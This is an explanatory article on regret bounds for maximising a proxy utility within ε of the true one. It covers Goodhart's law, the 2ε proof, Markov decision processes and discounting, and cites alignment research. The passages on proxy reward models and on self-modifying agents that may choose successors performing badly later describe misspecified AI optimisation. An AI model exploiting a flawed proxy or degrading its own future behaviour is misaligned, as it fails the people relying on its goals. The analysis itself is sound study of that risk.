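# Regret bounds for optimising a proxy utility function that is within epsilon of the true one

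## What do "proxy", "regret" and "within epsilon everywhere" mean?

People often maximise a proxy, a quantity that resembles the one they care about. Regret is how much less value they get than the best available option would have given them, and a regret bound is a mathematical guarantee that this loss won't exceed some amount. The simplest bound applies when the proxy is within epsilon everywhere, meaning that its value for every available option differs from the true value by at most a fixed amount, ε. The option with the highest proxy value then has a regret of at most 2ε.

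People make such substitutions because what they care about is hard to measure or write down. The philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*: we care about education and measure test scores, we care about health and count steps, we care about welfare and track gross domestic product. AI developers do this too. OpenAI would like to optimise how helpful a response is, but a human has to check each response carefully to judge that. So the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict what human judges would prefer, and optimises that prediction.

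### Four options and two scores

Suppose a school must buy one of four reading courses. These are its options, and x stands for any one of them. The *true utility* U gives the real value of each option, which here is how many points the pupils' reading will improve by over the year. The school cannot observe U before buying, so it uses a test-based forecast of the improvement for each course, on the same scale, and buys the course with the highest forecast. That forecast is the *proxy utility* U', the function that the school maximises in place of U.

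The *error* of the proxy on an option x is e(x) = U'(x) − U(x). It is positive when the proxy overrates the option and negative when the proxy underrates it.

| Course | True utility U | Proxy utility U' | Error e = U' − U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| B | 65 | 68 | +3 |
| C | 58 | 62 | +4 |
| D | 45 | 43 | −2 |

Course A has the highest true utility, so it is the *best option*, x*. Course B has the highest proxy utility, so it is the *chosen option*, x'. The *regret* is the true utility that the school loses by following the proxy:

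regret = U(x*) − U(x') = 70 − 65 = 5.

Regret here is a difference between two values of U, so the proxy's inflated score of 68 for course B is not part of the calculation. Regret cannot be negative, because no option beats x* under U. It is zero whenever the proxy ranks the best option first, however badly it scores the others. The proxy overrates course C more than any other course, but this error adds no regret because the school does not buy course C.

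A *uniform error* of ε means that the absolute error stays at or below ε on every available option:

|U'(x) − U(x)| ≤ ε for every x.

A proxy is "within epsilon everywhere" if its error is at most ε on every option the agent could choose, including options nobody has examined. In the table, the smallest ε that works is 4, because the largest errors, on courses A and C, are that size. If a publisher offers a fifth course and the forecast overrates it by 30, the proxy is no longer within 4 everywhere, even though the old scores have not changed.

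The *average error* is the expected absolute error when options are drawn from a stated distribution. It can be small even when the error on one option is large. For example, if a proxy is exact on 999 of 1,000 equally likely options and wrong by 100 on the other, its average error is 0.1 and its uniform error is 100.

The basic result is that if the uniform error is ε, the regret is at most 2ε. For the school, ε is 4 points, so the loss is at most 8. The actual loss is 5, which shows that the regret can be larger than ε.

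### What counts as a small epsilon?

Neth points out that decision theory normally fixes a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each gives a function that expresses the same preferences, but it can change the distance between the proxy and U. If we add 100 to every forecast in the table, the school still buys course B and still loses 5 points, but the largest error rises from 4 to 104. A claim that a proxy is within ε of the true utility therefore has a definite meaning only after someone has fixed a scale for U and shifted and rescaled the proxy to match it.

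Even then, whether ε is large or small depends on how much the options differ. The four courses range from 45 to 70 points, so a guarantee of losing at most 8 points rules out courses C and D. If all four were between 66 and 70, the same guarantee would rule out none of them.

A proxy may leave out features that matter, as a step count leaves out diet. It may include every feature but weigh them wrongly, for instance by adding two quantities when one matters more than the other. Or it may track a different quantity that tends to rise and fall with the real one. Neth distinguishes these cases because his analysis mainly concerns proxies that leave features out. The definition of error covers all of them, because it uses only the difference between the proxy's value and the true utility of each option.

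### Choices that unfold over time

Buying a course is a single decision, but many agents make a long series of decisions in which each one affects what is possible later. The usual model for this is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state), and a reward, which is a number the agent collects at each step. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it. "Turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it" is a policy for a thermostat whose states are temperatures.

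To compare policies one needs a single number for each. One method is to add up the rewards while giving later ones less weight. The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies each later step's reward once more, so that the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0.9 and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the total is 10. In general a constant reward of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The other common method is to take the long-run average reward per step, with no discounting. Because transitions are partly a matter of chance, both methods use expected values.

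Once every policy has a number, policies can take the place of the reading courses. The true reward function gives each policy a true utility, and the proxy reward function gives it a proxy utility. Regret is again the true utility of the best policy minus that of the chosen one.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies, called *Goodhart's law*, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. In his version, an observed statistical pattern is likely to break down when someone starts using it for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

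By now people use the name for so many things that its meaning has blurred, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark. They speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they sort the mechanisms under four names:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, and whoever selects the highest scores also selects the luckiest noise.
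- *Extremal*: very high scores occur in circumstances unlike the ones in which anybody checked the measure.
- *Causal*: the intervention itself breaks the link, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
- *Adversarial*: other people with aims of their own exploit the measure. The standard story, which may not be true, is of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

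In a small example from Neth, the true utility of a state of the world is the sum of its happiness x and its beauty y. Limited resources impose the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither quantity can be below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy counts happiness alone. An agent that starts at x = 3 and y = 3 and maximises the proxy moves resources from beauty to happiness until it reaches x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This raises the proxy from 3 to 4.25 but lowers the true utility from 6 to 4.25. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64, so the regret is about 2.4.

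*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) interprets Goodhart's law as the prediction that, past some critical point, further optimisation of an imperfect proxy lowers performance on the true objective.

But the proxy in Neth's example ignores one of the two things that matter. Its error is −y, which reaches −4.25, a large error in a world where the best attainable total is 6.64. Goodhart's law gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it leaves open whether a slightly wrong proxy leads to only a slightly worse result or can lead to an arbitrarily bad one.

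### Where the question came from

Eric Langlois posed this question in almost the same terms in *Bounding Goodhart's Law* (July 2018), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The post works with Markov decision processes and compares the policy that is best for an approximate reward function with the policy that is best for the true one. Langlois finds that optimising a slightly wrong reward function gives only a slightly worse result, "for the appropriate definition of 'slightly wrong'". Here that means the error is at most ε everywhere, and the loss is then at most 2ε.

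That definition matters because other natural readings of "slightly wrong" give the opposite answer. In one of Langlois's examples, an agent chooses a point on the number line. The true reward is 1 at the point 1 and 0 everywhere else, while the proxy puts its reward of 1 at 0.999 instead. The proxy's peak is only 0.001 away from the true one, but the proxy underrates the point 1 by 1 and overrates 0.999 by 1. The uniform error therefore equals the full range of the reward. An agent that maximises this proxy chooses 0.999 and receives a true reward of 0.

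Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a less obvious example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. People often choose things for what they lead to. Someone may eat vegetables for her health while disliking the taste, and a system that learns from her choices may conclude that she enjoys them. They show the effect of this kind of confusion in a Markov decision process with three states. The agent rarely leaves a common state with reward 0. When it does, it reaches an instrumental goal with reward −1, from which it can go on to a terminal goal with a large reward M and then return to the common state. The proxy agrees with the true reward except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20. For large M and a small enough chance of leaving the common state, the policy with the highest average proxy reward goes to the instrumental goal and stays there. Its true average reward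 is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

The example from Marklund and colleagues is consistent with the 2ε bound. Suppose the reward M is 100 and the agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance of leaving the common state at each attempt. The best policy then earns an average of just under 1 per step, since it collects the reward of 100 only about once every hundred steps. The proxy gives a reward of 5 at the instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1, so the error is 6 and 2ε is 12. An error of 6 is small compared with the reward of 100 but large compared with an average of 1. The best and worst policies differ by only about 2 per step, so the bound holds but rules out no policy. Marklund and colleagues call the error slight because the proxy only slightly conflates means with ends, but the bound depends on the largest gap between the proxy and true rewards, which can still be large.

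David Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart effects, gave an early reply to Langlois in a comment under *Bounding Goodhart's Law*. He argued that the result applies only to the regressional kind, because it assumes a correct model of the system and no adversary. But the inequality holds whatever caused the errors, as long as they are capped on every option. His objection has more force against the assumption that they are capped, since a change of circumstances or a clever opponent could push an error past any cap we had assumed.

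John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, later used the same 2ε inequality to argue that the damage described by Goodhart's law comes from proxies that are close to the true utility function in some regions and far from it in others, not from proxies that are close everywhere. He made this argument in a comment on the forum post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which announced the paper by Karwowski and colleagues, and again in 2024 in reply to Joe Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), which examined the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation.

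The same issue comes up in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue. The other participant asks Wentworth why a reward model that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" should be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that a little off is fine as long as it's a little off everywhere, but that in many situations human ratings are spectacularly far from what humans want.

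## How much can be lost by maximising a proxy that is within epsilon everywhere?

The most an agent can lose is 2ε, and the proof takes a few lines. Start with the regret, U(x*) − U(x'), then add and subtract the proxy utility of both options. The total stays the same, but it now falls into three parts:

regret = [U(x*) − U'(x*)] + [U'(x*) − U'(x')] + [U'(x') − U(x')].

The first bracket is the amount by which the proxy underrates the best option, which is at most ε. The second is zero or negative, because x' has the highest proxy utility. The third is the amount by which the proxy overrates the chosen option, which is also at most ε. So the regret is at most 2ε.

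In the worst case, the proxy is ε too low at the true optimum and ε too high at the option the agent picks, as Wentworth wrote in a comment under his March 2022 post *Why Agent Foundations*.

The same three brackets also give a sharper result. The first equals −e(x*) and the third equals e(x'), so

regret = e(x') − e(x*) − [U'(x') − U'(x*)].

This is an exact formula. The bracket that remains is the chosen option's lead over the best option under the proxy. It can't be negative, so leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger:

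regret ≤ e(x') − e(x*) ≤ span of the error ≤ 2ε.

The span of the error is its largest value minus its smallest. For the school that bought course B, the error ranges from −4 on course A to +4 on course C, so the span is 8. The error on B is +3, which is 7 more than the error on A. The forecast puts B ahead of A by 2 points, so the regret is 7 − 2 = 5.

Only differences between errors matter here, so an error that is the same on every option costs nothing.

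Here is a smaller example with ε = 0.05.

| Option | True utility U | Proxy utility U' | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.87 | +0.05 |

The agent picks B and loses 0.08. The errors differ by 0.10, the maximum of 2ε, but the loss is 0.02 less than that because B scores 0.02 higher under the proxy.

### Why the factor of 2 cannot be lowered

The two worst cases that the proof adds together can occur at once. For example, if two options have true utilities 2ε and 0, and the proxy gives both of them ε, then each error has size ε and the options tie under the proxy. An agent that picks the worse one loses exactly 2ε.

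That example depends on an unlucky tie-break, but a small change removes the tie. Let the true utilities be 1.9ε and 0, and the proxy utilities 0.9ε and ε. The errors are still −ε and +ε, but the agent now strictly prefers the worse option and loses 1.9ε. The same construction works with 1.99 or 1.999 in place of 1.9, so no bound below 2ε holds in general.

If the agent knows only U' and ε, no other single option has a better guarantee than x'. Suppose the agent picks an option y. In the worst case, y is worth ε less than its proxy score and the highest-scoring alternative is worth ε more than its own, so the agent loses 2ε plus the alternative's lead over y under the proxy. This loss is smallest when y is x', the option with the highest proxy score, so x' is the *minimax regret* choice, the one whose worst-case loss is smallest. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application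 to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that researchers have widely studied this criterion as a tool for decision support.

Picking at random among tied options reduces the worst expected loss, but by less as the number of options grows. With n tied options, the worst expected loss falls from 2ε to 2ε(1 − 1/n), which is ε for two options and 1.8ε for ten.

### Imperfect maximisers and stronger search

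The proof assumed that the agent finds the option with the highest proxy utility, but AI training usually doesn't produce such an agent. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that approximation, estimation and optimisation errors guarantee a gap between what a trained model does and the objective its developers specified.

The bound can absorb such a gap. Suppose the proxy utility of the chosen option is within δ (delta) of the highest available. The middle bracket is then at most δ instead of at most zero, and

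regret ≤ 2ε + δ.

Langlois's original statement in *Bounding Goodhart's Law* has this form. He caps each of the three brackets at ε, which gives a regret of at most 3ε. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive a similar sum for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Their regret bound adds the planner's shortfall to two error terms, one for the chosen policy and one for the worst case over all policies. The δ also covers cases where no highest option exists, such as when proxy scores get ever closer to 1 without reaching it. The agent can then make δ as small as it likes.

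The bound doesn't depend on the number of options. An agent that compares four billion options has the same guarantee as one that compares four, provided the proxy is within ε of the true utility on all of them. Searching harder affects the bound only by making δ smaller.

Harder search can still make the outcome worse. Suppose a weak search finds only option A from the table above, with a true utility of 0.90. A stronger search also finds B, prefers its proxy score of 0.87 to A's 0.85, and ends up with a true utility of 0.82. This is Goodhart's law at work, but the uniform cap limits the damage. If the agent moves from any option y to an option z with a proxy score at least as high, then

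U(z) ≥ U'(z) − ε ≥ U'(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

However long the search goes on, the agent never ends up more than 2ε below any option it held along the way.

Neth distinguishes "ideal proxy loss", which is the regret as defined here, from "actual proxy loss", which is the true utility lost compared with leaving things as they are. Actual proxy loss is never larger than ideal proxy loss, so 2ε caps both. Neth also considers someone who could give up some true utility to find and maximise the true utility function instead. This is worthwhile only if the amount given up is no more than the ideal proxy loss, so with a uniform error of ε, it is never worth giving up more than 2ε.

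### Uncertain outcomes

An agent often chooses between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the proxy is within ε of the true utility on every possible outcome. A lottery's expected error is the probability-weighted average of the errors on its outcomes, so it also lies between −ε and +ε. Each lottery's expected proxy utility is therefore within ε of its expected true utility, and an agent that maximises expected proxy utility loses at most 2ε of expected true utility.

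*Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) uses this fact in a proof about agents that act on probabilistic forecasts. An agent's regret here is how much it would have gained by consistently swapping one action for another. One step of the proof replaces the agent's utility function with a nearby one from a finite list. If the actions stay the same, the replacement changes the expected regret by at most twice the largest distance between the two functions.

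But the averaging works only if both expectations use the same probabilities. Suppose an agent with a perfect proxy (ε = 0) can choose between a certain utility of 0.6 and a gamble that gives 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The agent believes the gamble wins with probability 0.7, but the real probability is 0.5. It takes the gamble and gets an expected utility of 0.5, losing 0.1 solely because of its mistaken probability.

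Manheim is right, in this case, that Langlois's result assumes a correct model of the system. The 2ε bound would still hold if we counted the agent's mistaken probabilities as part of the error on each lottery, but then a cap on the error for outcomes alone would not be enough to determine ε. Zhu and colleagues give the term to add, which for a single decision is the range of the utility function multiplied by the largest difference between the agent's probability and the true probability of any event. In the gamble this is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and an agent can easily lose more utility from slightly wrong beliefs than from slightly wrong values.

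### When a slightly wrong proxy still finds the best option

Small errors often cause no regret. If x* beats every alternative by more than 2ε under the true utility, choosing an alternative would mean a regret above 2ε, which is impossible, so the agent chooses x*.

Checking that condition requires knowing U, but a similar condition uses only the proxy. If the highest proxy score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, the option with that score must be the best, because its score is at most ε too high and every other option's score is at most ε too low.

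A lead smaller than 2ε still tightens the bound. If the runner-up is behind by such a lead, m, under the proxy, the regret is at most 2ε − m. In the example with A and B, the bound is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, which is exactly what the agent loses. For the school, the bound is 8 − 2 = 6 points, and the actual loss is 5.

Zhu and colleagues bound the error in each policy's predicted value separately. If a new policy's predicted advantage over a reference policy exceeds the sum of their two error bounds, the new policy is truly better. Under the resulting rule, the agent adopts the new policy only when its predicted advantage is large enough, and otherwise gathers more evidence about the model. In practice one has to estimate the bounds, and the calibrated version of the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

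The rule was tested on three benchmarks in which language models call software tools. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, the agent alone succeeded on an average of 63% of tasks. Always following the model's predictions reduced this to 51%, while the rule raised it to 92%. These results suggest that comparing the advantage with the error is useful even when the caps are only estimates, though they don't test the 2ε bound itself.

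Zhu and colleagues also prove that an arbitrarily small error in a model's predicted transitions can reverse the ranking of two actions. This happens when the actions are nearly tied, so choosing the wrong one loses little utility.

### Which scale should we measure epsilon on?

Because rescaling the proxy changes ε but not the agent's choice, we are free to replace U' with aU' + c, where a is a positive number and c is any constant. We can pick whichever a and c bring the proxy closest to U, and measure ε after that adjustment. With the scale of U held fixed, the best ε is the smallest value that

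max over x of |aU'(x) + c − U(x)|

can take, or get arbitrarily close to, for a above zero and any c.

For example, if U runs from 0 to 1 and the proxy is ten times U, the raw error is as large as 9. Dividing the proxy by 10 reduces the error to zero, but even without this rescaling, an agent maximising the proxy chooses optimally. If we can only add a constant to the proxy, the best constant centres the errors around zero, which makes ε half the difference between the largest and smallest errors.

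The forecasts for the four reading courses leave little room for improvement. Multiplying them by about 1.087 and subtracting about 5.6 reduces the largest error from 4 points to about 3.83, which lowers the guaranteed limit on the loss from 8 points to about 7.7.

This freedom also shows when ε is too large to be useful. Setting a very close to zero makes any proxy almost constant, and a constant halfway between the highest and lowest values of U has a largest error of half the range. Even a useless proxy can therefore get an ε barely above half the range of U. Doubling that ε bounds the loss by about the whole range, which the loss can never exceed anyway. For the reading courses, which range over 25 points, an ε of 12.5 would carry no information.

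Economists run into the same problem when they ask how close a person's behaviour is to a theory. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, study people who nearly obey the axioms of expected utility theory. They show that such a person's preferences have a utility function u close to a function ℓ of the standard expected-utility form. They stress that the result would be meaningless without a common normalisation.

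In their first theorem, both functions therefore run from 0 to 1 and agree on every prize that someone receives for certain. They measure departures from the theory on compound lotteries, whose prizes are themselves lotteries. The axiom they relax implies that the value of a compound lottery is the weighted average of the values of its parts. If the value a person assigns to each compound lottery differs from this average by less than 0.01, then u and ℓ differ by less than 0.01(n − 1), where n is the number of possible prizes. With three possible prizes, they differ by less than 0.02.

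The 2ε bound implies that someone who chooses among three-prize lotteries by maximising ℓ instead of u loses less than 0.04, or 4% of the difference in utility between the worst and best prizes. Chambers and Echenique conclude more generally that maximising the nearby function gives an approximate optimum for the original.

### A small loss can come with a very different choice

The bound limits how much worse the chosen option is than the best one, but the two can still be very different. For example, two cities might be almost equally good places to live for completely different reasons, and a tiny error in the proxy could change which one someone chooses.

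Even when the true utility has a single peak, a small error in the proxy can shift the choice by a much larger amount. Let the options be the numbers from −1 to 1, with true utility U(x) = −x², so that the best option is 0. If ε is 0.01, the regret is at most 0.02, so the chosen x must satisfy x² ≤ 0.02, which allows it to be as far as 0.141 from the best option. A proxy that scores 0.141 too high by 0.01 and every other option too low by 0.01 would choose 0.141.

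The same reasoning works for other functions with *quadratic growth*. *Lipschitz and Hölder stability of optimization problems and generalized equations* (2016) defines this condition for a function to be minimised, whose value must rise by at least ηd² at a distance d from the best point, for some positive constant η and all points near the best one. For a utility function, the value must fall by at least that much instead. If the condition holds for all options, the 2ε bound gives ηd² ≤ 2ε, so the choice lies at most √(2ε/η) from the best option. Reducing this guaranteed distance by a factor of ten requires making ε a hundred times smaller.

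### Smooth errors usually cost much less

Suppose U(x) is still −x² but the error is 0.01x. On the interval from −1 to 1, the error's largest absolute value is again 0.01, so the bound still allows a loss of 0.02. The proxy, −x² + 0.01x, peaks at x = 0.005, so the regret is 0.005² = 0.000025, or 1/800 of the bound.

The loss is this small because U is nearly flat around its peak, and this error changes too slowly to move the choice far. We can make that precise by capping the slope of the error as well as its size. Suppose the error changes by at most L times the distance between any two options, and suppose U has quadratic growth. If x' lies at distance d from x*, the sharper form of the bound gives

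ηd² ≤ regret ≤ e(x') − e(x*) ≤ Ld.

Comparing the two ends shows that d ≤ L/η, so the regret is at most L²/η. In the example, η is 1 and L is 0.01, so the distance is at most 0.01 and the regret at most 0.0001. Because the bound on the regret depends on the square of the error's slope, a tenth of the slope gives a hundredth of the bound. *Let data talk* (2023) applies a result of this type to inferring causes from measurements. There too, the solution moves in proportion to the disturbance if the objective has this growth near its optimum and the slope of the disturbance is small.

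Calculus gives the exact figure when U is a quadratic and the error is a straight line. Let k be the curvature of U at its peak, so that moving a distance d away costs kd²/2. An error with slope s moves the peak of the proxy by s/k, because that is where the downward slope of U cancels the upward slope of the error. The regret is then

(k/2)(s/k)² = s²/(2k).

With k = 2 and s = 0.01, this gives the shift of 0.005 and the loss of 0.000025 found above. Spokoiny (2025), in *Sharp bounds in perturbed smooth optimization*, proves the result for any number of dimensions and extends it to smooth functions that are not exactly quadratic, with explicit bounds on the remaining error. He also shows how to reduce other smooth perturbations to the linear case.

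A cap on the size of the error isn't enough for this improvement, because it doesn't limit the error's slope. Suppose the error on −x² is −0.01 cos(22.2x). This error is −0.01 at 0 and rises to +0.01 at a distance of 0.141 on either side, and the proxy has a dip at the true optimum. The proxy's highest points are at about 0.095 and −0.095, where the regret is about 0.009. That is roughly 360 times the loss from the straight-line error, although both proxies are within 0.01 of the true utility everywhere. The error is smooth, but its slope reaches 0.22, which makes L²/η larger than the 2ε we already had.

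The loss also depends on the shape of the set of options. In the work on heart transplantation, the researchers want to learn how much weight each person gives to the different features of a transplant policy. They write the weights as a list of non-negative numbers whose squares add up to 1, which is a point on a sphere of radius 1. Suppose the available options also fill that part of the sphere, and an option's utility is the weighted sum of its features. The best option then has features equal to the true weights, and its utility is 1. If the estimated weights lie at a distance w from the true ones, the agent picks the option that matches its estimate, which has a true utility of 1 − w²/2. A weight error of 0.1 therefore lowers the true utility by only 0.005.

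The loss can be much larger if there are just two options. Suppose one option has only the first feature and the other has only the second. If the true weights slightly favour the first feature and the estimated weights, at the same distance of 0.1, slightly favour the second, the agent picks the wrong option and loses about 0.07. There are no options in between, so a small error in the weights can switch the agent from one option to the other.

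A small regret is no evidence that the proxy is close to the true utility. If one option is better than the others on every feature, an agent will choose it with almost any weights, including badly wrong ones. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* makes this point about transplant policies. Its method aims to recover the weights themselves, because accurate weights carry over to a different set of feasible policies, while a regret bound generally doesn't.

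## What happens to the bound when the agent acts over many steps?

When an agent makes a series of decisions, the 2ε bound holds if each policy's total proxy reward is within ε of its total true reward. But people usually know or assume something about the error in a single reward, not in the total. If the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward for every action in every state, how much can the agent lose in total?

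Take any policy and follow it for H steps. Changing the reward function changes how we score what happens, not what happens, so the policy passes through the same states with the same probabilities either way. Each step adds an error of at most ε, so the two totals differ by at most Hε. The one-step proof then doubles this:

regret ≤ 2Hε.

With discounting, the errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ), so

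regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

If we score policies by their long-run average reward instead, the regret is at most 2ε per step and the horizon drops out.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove the discounted bound and show that it is tight, because the worst case for a single decision, in which the agent breaks a tie under the proxy the wrong way, can recur at every step.

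Tětek and colleagues show that random errors needn't cancel out over many steps. In their example, one action is always worth 1 and the other 1 − 2ε, and each proxy reward is too high or too low by ε at random, except that it can't exceed 1. The two actions tie under the proxy a quarter of the time. If the agent takes the worse one whenever they tie, its expected loss is ε/2 per step, which adds up to a quarter of the upper bound. The errors don't cancel because the agent would choose the better action without them, so errors in that action's favour bring no gain to offset the losses.

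### Is the bound too weak to be useful?

If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. With an ε of 0.01, the agent loses at most 2. A larger γ raises the bound and the highest possible total by the same factor, so the bound stays at 2% of the maximum.

A commenter on the forum post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless calls this bound "horrible". The commenter is very probably Alex Turner, since he mentions proving "the power-seeking theorems" during his PhD, and Turner's thesis is *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

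The complaint is justified when rewards are sparse. If the only reward is a single 1 for finishing a task, the agent can't get more than 1 in total, so a guarantee of losing at most 2 rules nothing out. The agent can lose everything. Suppose a robot needs ten steps to reach its goal, where it gets the reward of 1 and the task ends. With γ = 0.99, going straight there is worth about 0.90. The proxy is exact except in the room where the robot starts, where it gives 0.01 per step instead of 0. Staying in that room forever has a proxy value of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so the robot never leaves, and its true total is 0.

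In this setting, ε would have to be 0.0005 or less to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. Langlois also remarks in *Bounding Goodhart's Law* that Goodhart's law matters more when rewards are sparse, though he is concerned with a proxy that puts the reward in the wrong place. In this example, the proxy rewards the goal exactly as it should, and the loss comes from tiny false rewards that the robot can collect indefinitely.

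The bound also assumes the largest possible error at every step. Langlois points out that the proxy needs to be accurate only in the states that the best policy or the chosen policy often visits. For example, if the robot could collect the false reward on only one step in ten, waiting would be worth only about 0.1 under the proxy, and the robot would go to the goal.

If an agent earns rewards steadily, the multi-step bound is about as good as the one-step bound. For a long task with one payoff at the end, ε must be far smaller than 0.01 for the bound to be useful.

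### Do errors compound?

Another objection is that small errors compound, because each decision limits the next. Someone who pivots a little too fast loses some balance, makes a worse correction, and a second later falls and breaks a hip. A bound that grows only in proportion to the number of steps may therefore seem too low.

But errors in the reward don't compound in this way. The proxy is also within ε of the true reward in every state after the fall, so an agent that foresees the fall will account for nearly all of the true reward it would lose. The problem arises when the agent doesn't foresee the fall, or foresees it and still fails to avoid it.

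A small error in the agent's probabilities can cause a large loss even when it knows every reward exactly. For example, walking fast earns 1 per step but carries a 1% chance per step of a fatal fall, after which all rewards are 0. Walking carefully earns 0.99 per step and is safe. With γ = 0.99, careful walking is worth 99 and fast walking about 50. An agent that believes fast walking is safe is wrong about the chance of a fall by only 0.01, but it values fast walking at 100, chooses it, and loses almost half of what it could have had.

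Tětek and colleagues bound the loss for agents of this kind. If the agent's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most ε, it loses at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound on regret is 99.5 out of a possible 100. The bound is provably within a factor of two of the worst case, and the regret in the walking example is about half the bound. If the error of 0.01 is in the rewards instead, the regret is at most 2.

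The bounds that Zhu and colleagues derive for a fixed number of steps have both kinds of error in them. Let ε_r be the largest error in any reward and ε_p the largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an agent that plans perfectly with its model, their result gives

regret ≤ 2Hε_r + H(H − 1)ε_p.

The second term grows with the square of the horizon, because a wrong prediction at any step can affect the reward at every later step. Over 100 steps, with both errors at 0.01, the reward error adds 2 to the bound and the transition error adds 99. The transition term would also be 2 if ε_p were about 0.0002.

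An agent can also plan with the wrong discount factor. Suppose the correct factor is 0.999 but the agent uses 0.99, and it must choose between two plans. The first gives a reward of 1 at each of the first 69 steps and nothing afterwards. The second gives nothing for 69 steps and then 1 at every step after that. At 0.99 the first plan is worth slightly more, about 50.02 against 49.98. At 0.999 the first is worth about 67 and the second about 933. The agent picks the first and loses roughly 867 out of a possible 1,000. The bound by Tětek and colleagues gives the same loss for these two discount factors.

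### Why does the loss grow for some agents and not for others?

The bounds so far measure loss from the start. Tětek and colleagues instead measure how much the agent will lose from a later step t onward, compared with what is still attainable. They don't discount this loss for the steps that have already passed, so it is the loss as seen by someone living at step t who shares the original utility function.

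Tětek and colleagues also let their agents modify themselves. At each step the agent chooses an action and the policy it will use at the next step. They assume that self-modification has no direct effect on the environment or on the agent's utility.

An agent that perfectly optimises a proxy within ε of the true utility loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), measured from any step. It judges every possible successor by its current proxy and won't choose one that does worse by that standard. At step 1,000 it therefore still behaves optimally under its original proxy, which is still within ε of the true utility.

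Now take an agent that has the right utility function but optimises imperfectly, so that its plan at the start is within ε of the best possible total. A loss of L from step t onwards lowers that initial total by only γᵗ⁻¹L. The agent can therefore turn itself into something that will do badly later, as long as the later loss is at most

ε/γᵗ⁻¹, capped at 1/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted loss is 0.01 at the start, about 0.03 after 100 steps and about 1.5 after 500. After about 917 steps it reaches 100, the maximum possible loss. With heavier discounting, the permitted loss reaches its maximum sooner. If γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10, and the permitted loss reaches it after 66 steps.

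A fixed policy that is within ε of the best from every situation doesn't have this problem, because it meets that standard at every step. A self-modifying agent can meet the standard while choosing a successor that doesn't. A perfect optimiser never does this, because it won't accept any loss according to its own utility function.

Whether the later loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. If we discount later rewards as much as the agent does, the total loss from the start is still only ε. But designers may use a discount factor just because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, and then the later loss matters in full.

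This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that an imperfect optimiser needn't deteriorate this way. But they also show that the exponential growth returns when an agent has slightly wrong values and optimises imperfectly, so for an agent that can rewrite itself, the reassuring result about wrong values depends on perfect optimisation. In a single decision, by contrast, a shortfall of δ in optimisation adds only δ to the bound.

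### Errors in estimated values

Many agents estimate how good each state is and take whichever action looks best, rather than planning a whole policy. The *optimal value function* V* gives the highest expected total reward attainable from each state, and *optimal action values* give the expected total reward from taking a particular action in a state and behaving optimally afterwards.

If every estimated action value is within ε of the correct one, the one-step bound implies that the agent's action in any state is worth at most 2ε less than the best action there. The agent may lose this much at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

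If the agent estimates V* instead, it scores an action by adding the immediate reward to γ times the estimated value of the next state. If it knows the rewards and transition probabilities, only the estimate is wrong, so the error in the score is at most γε and the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) give the same constant. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) slightly tightened an earlier bound of this kind by Bertsekas and extended it to Q-learning, a method that learns action values. They saw the bound as a partial justification for approximating value functions, because it shows that small errors can't produce arbitrarily bad behaviour.

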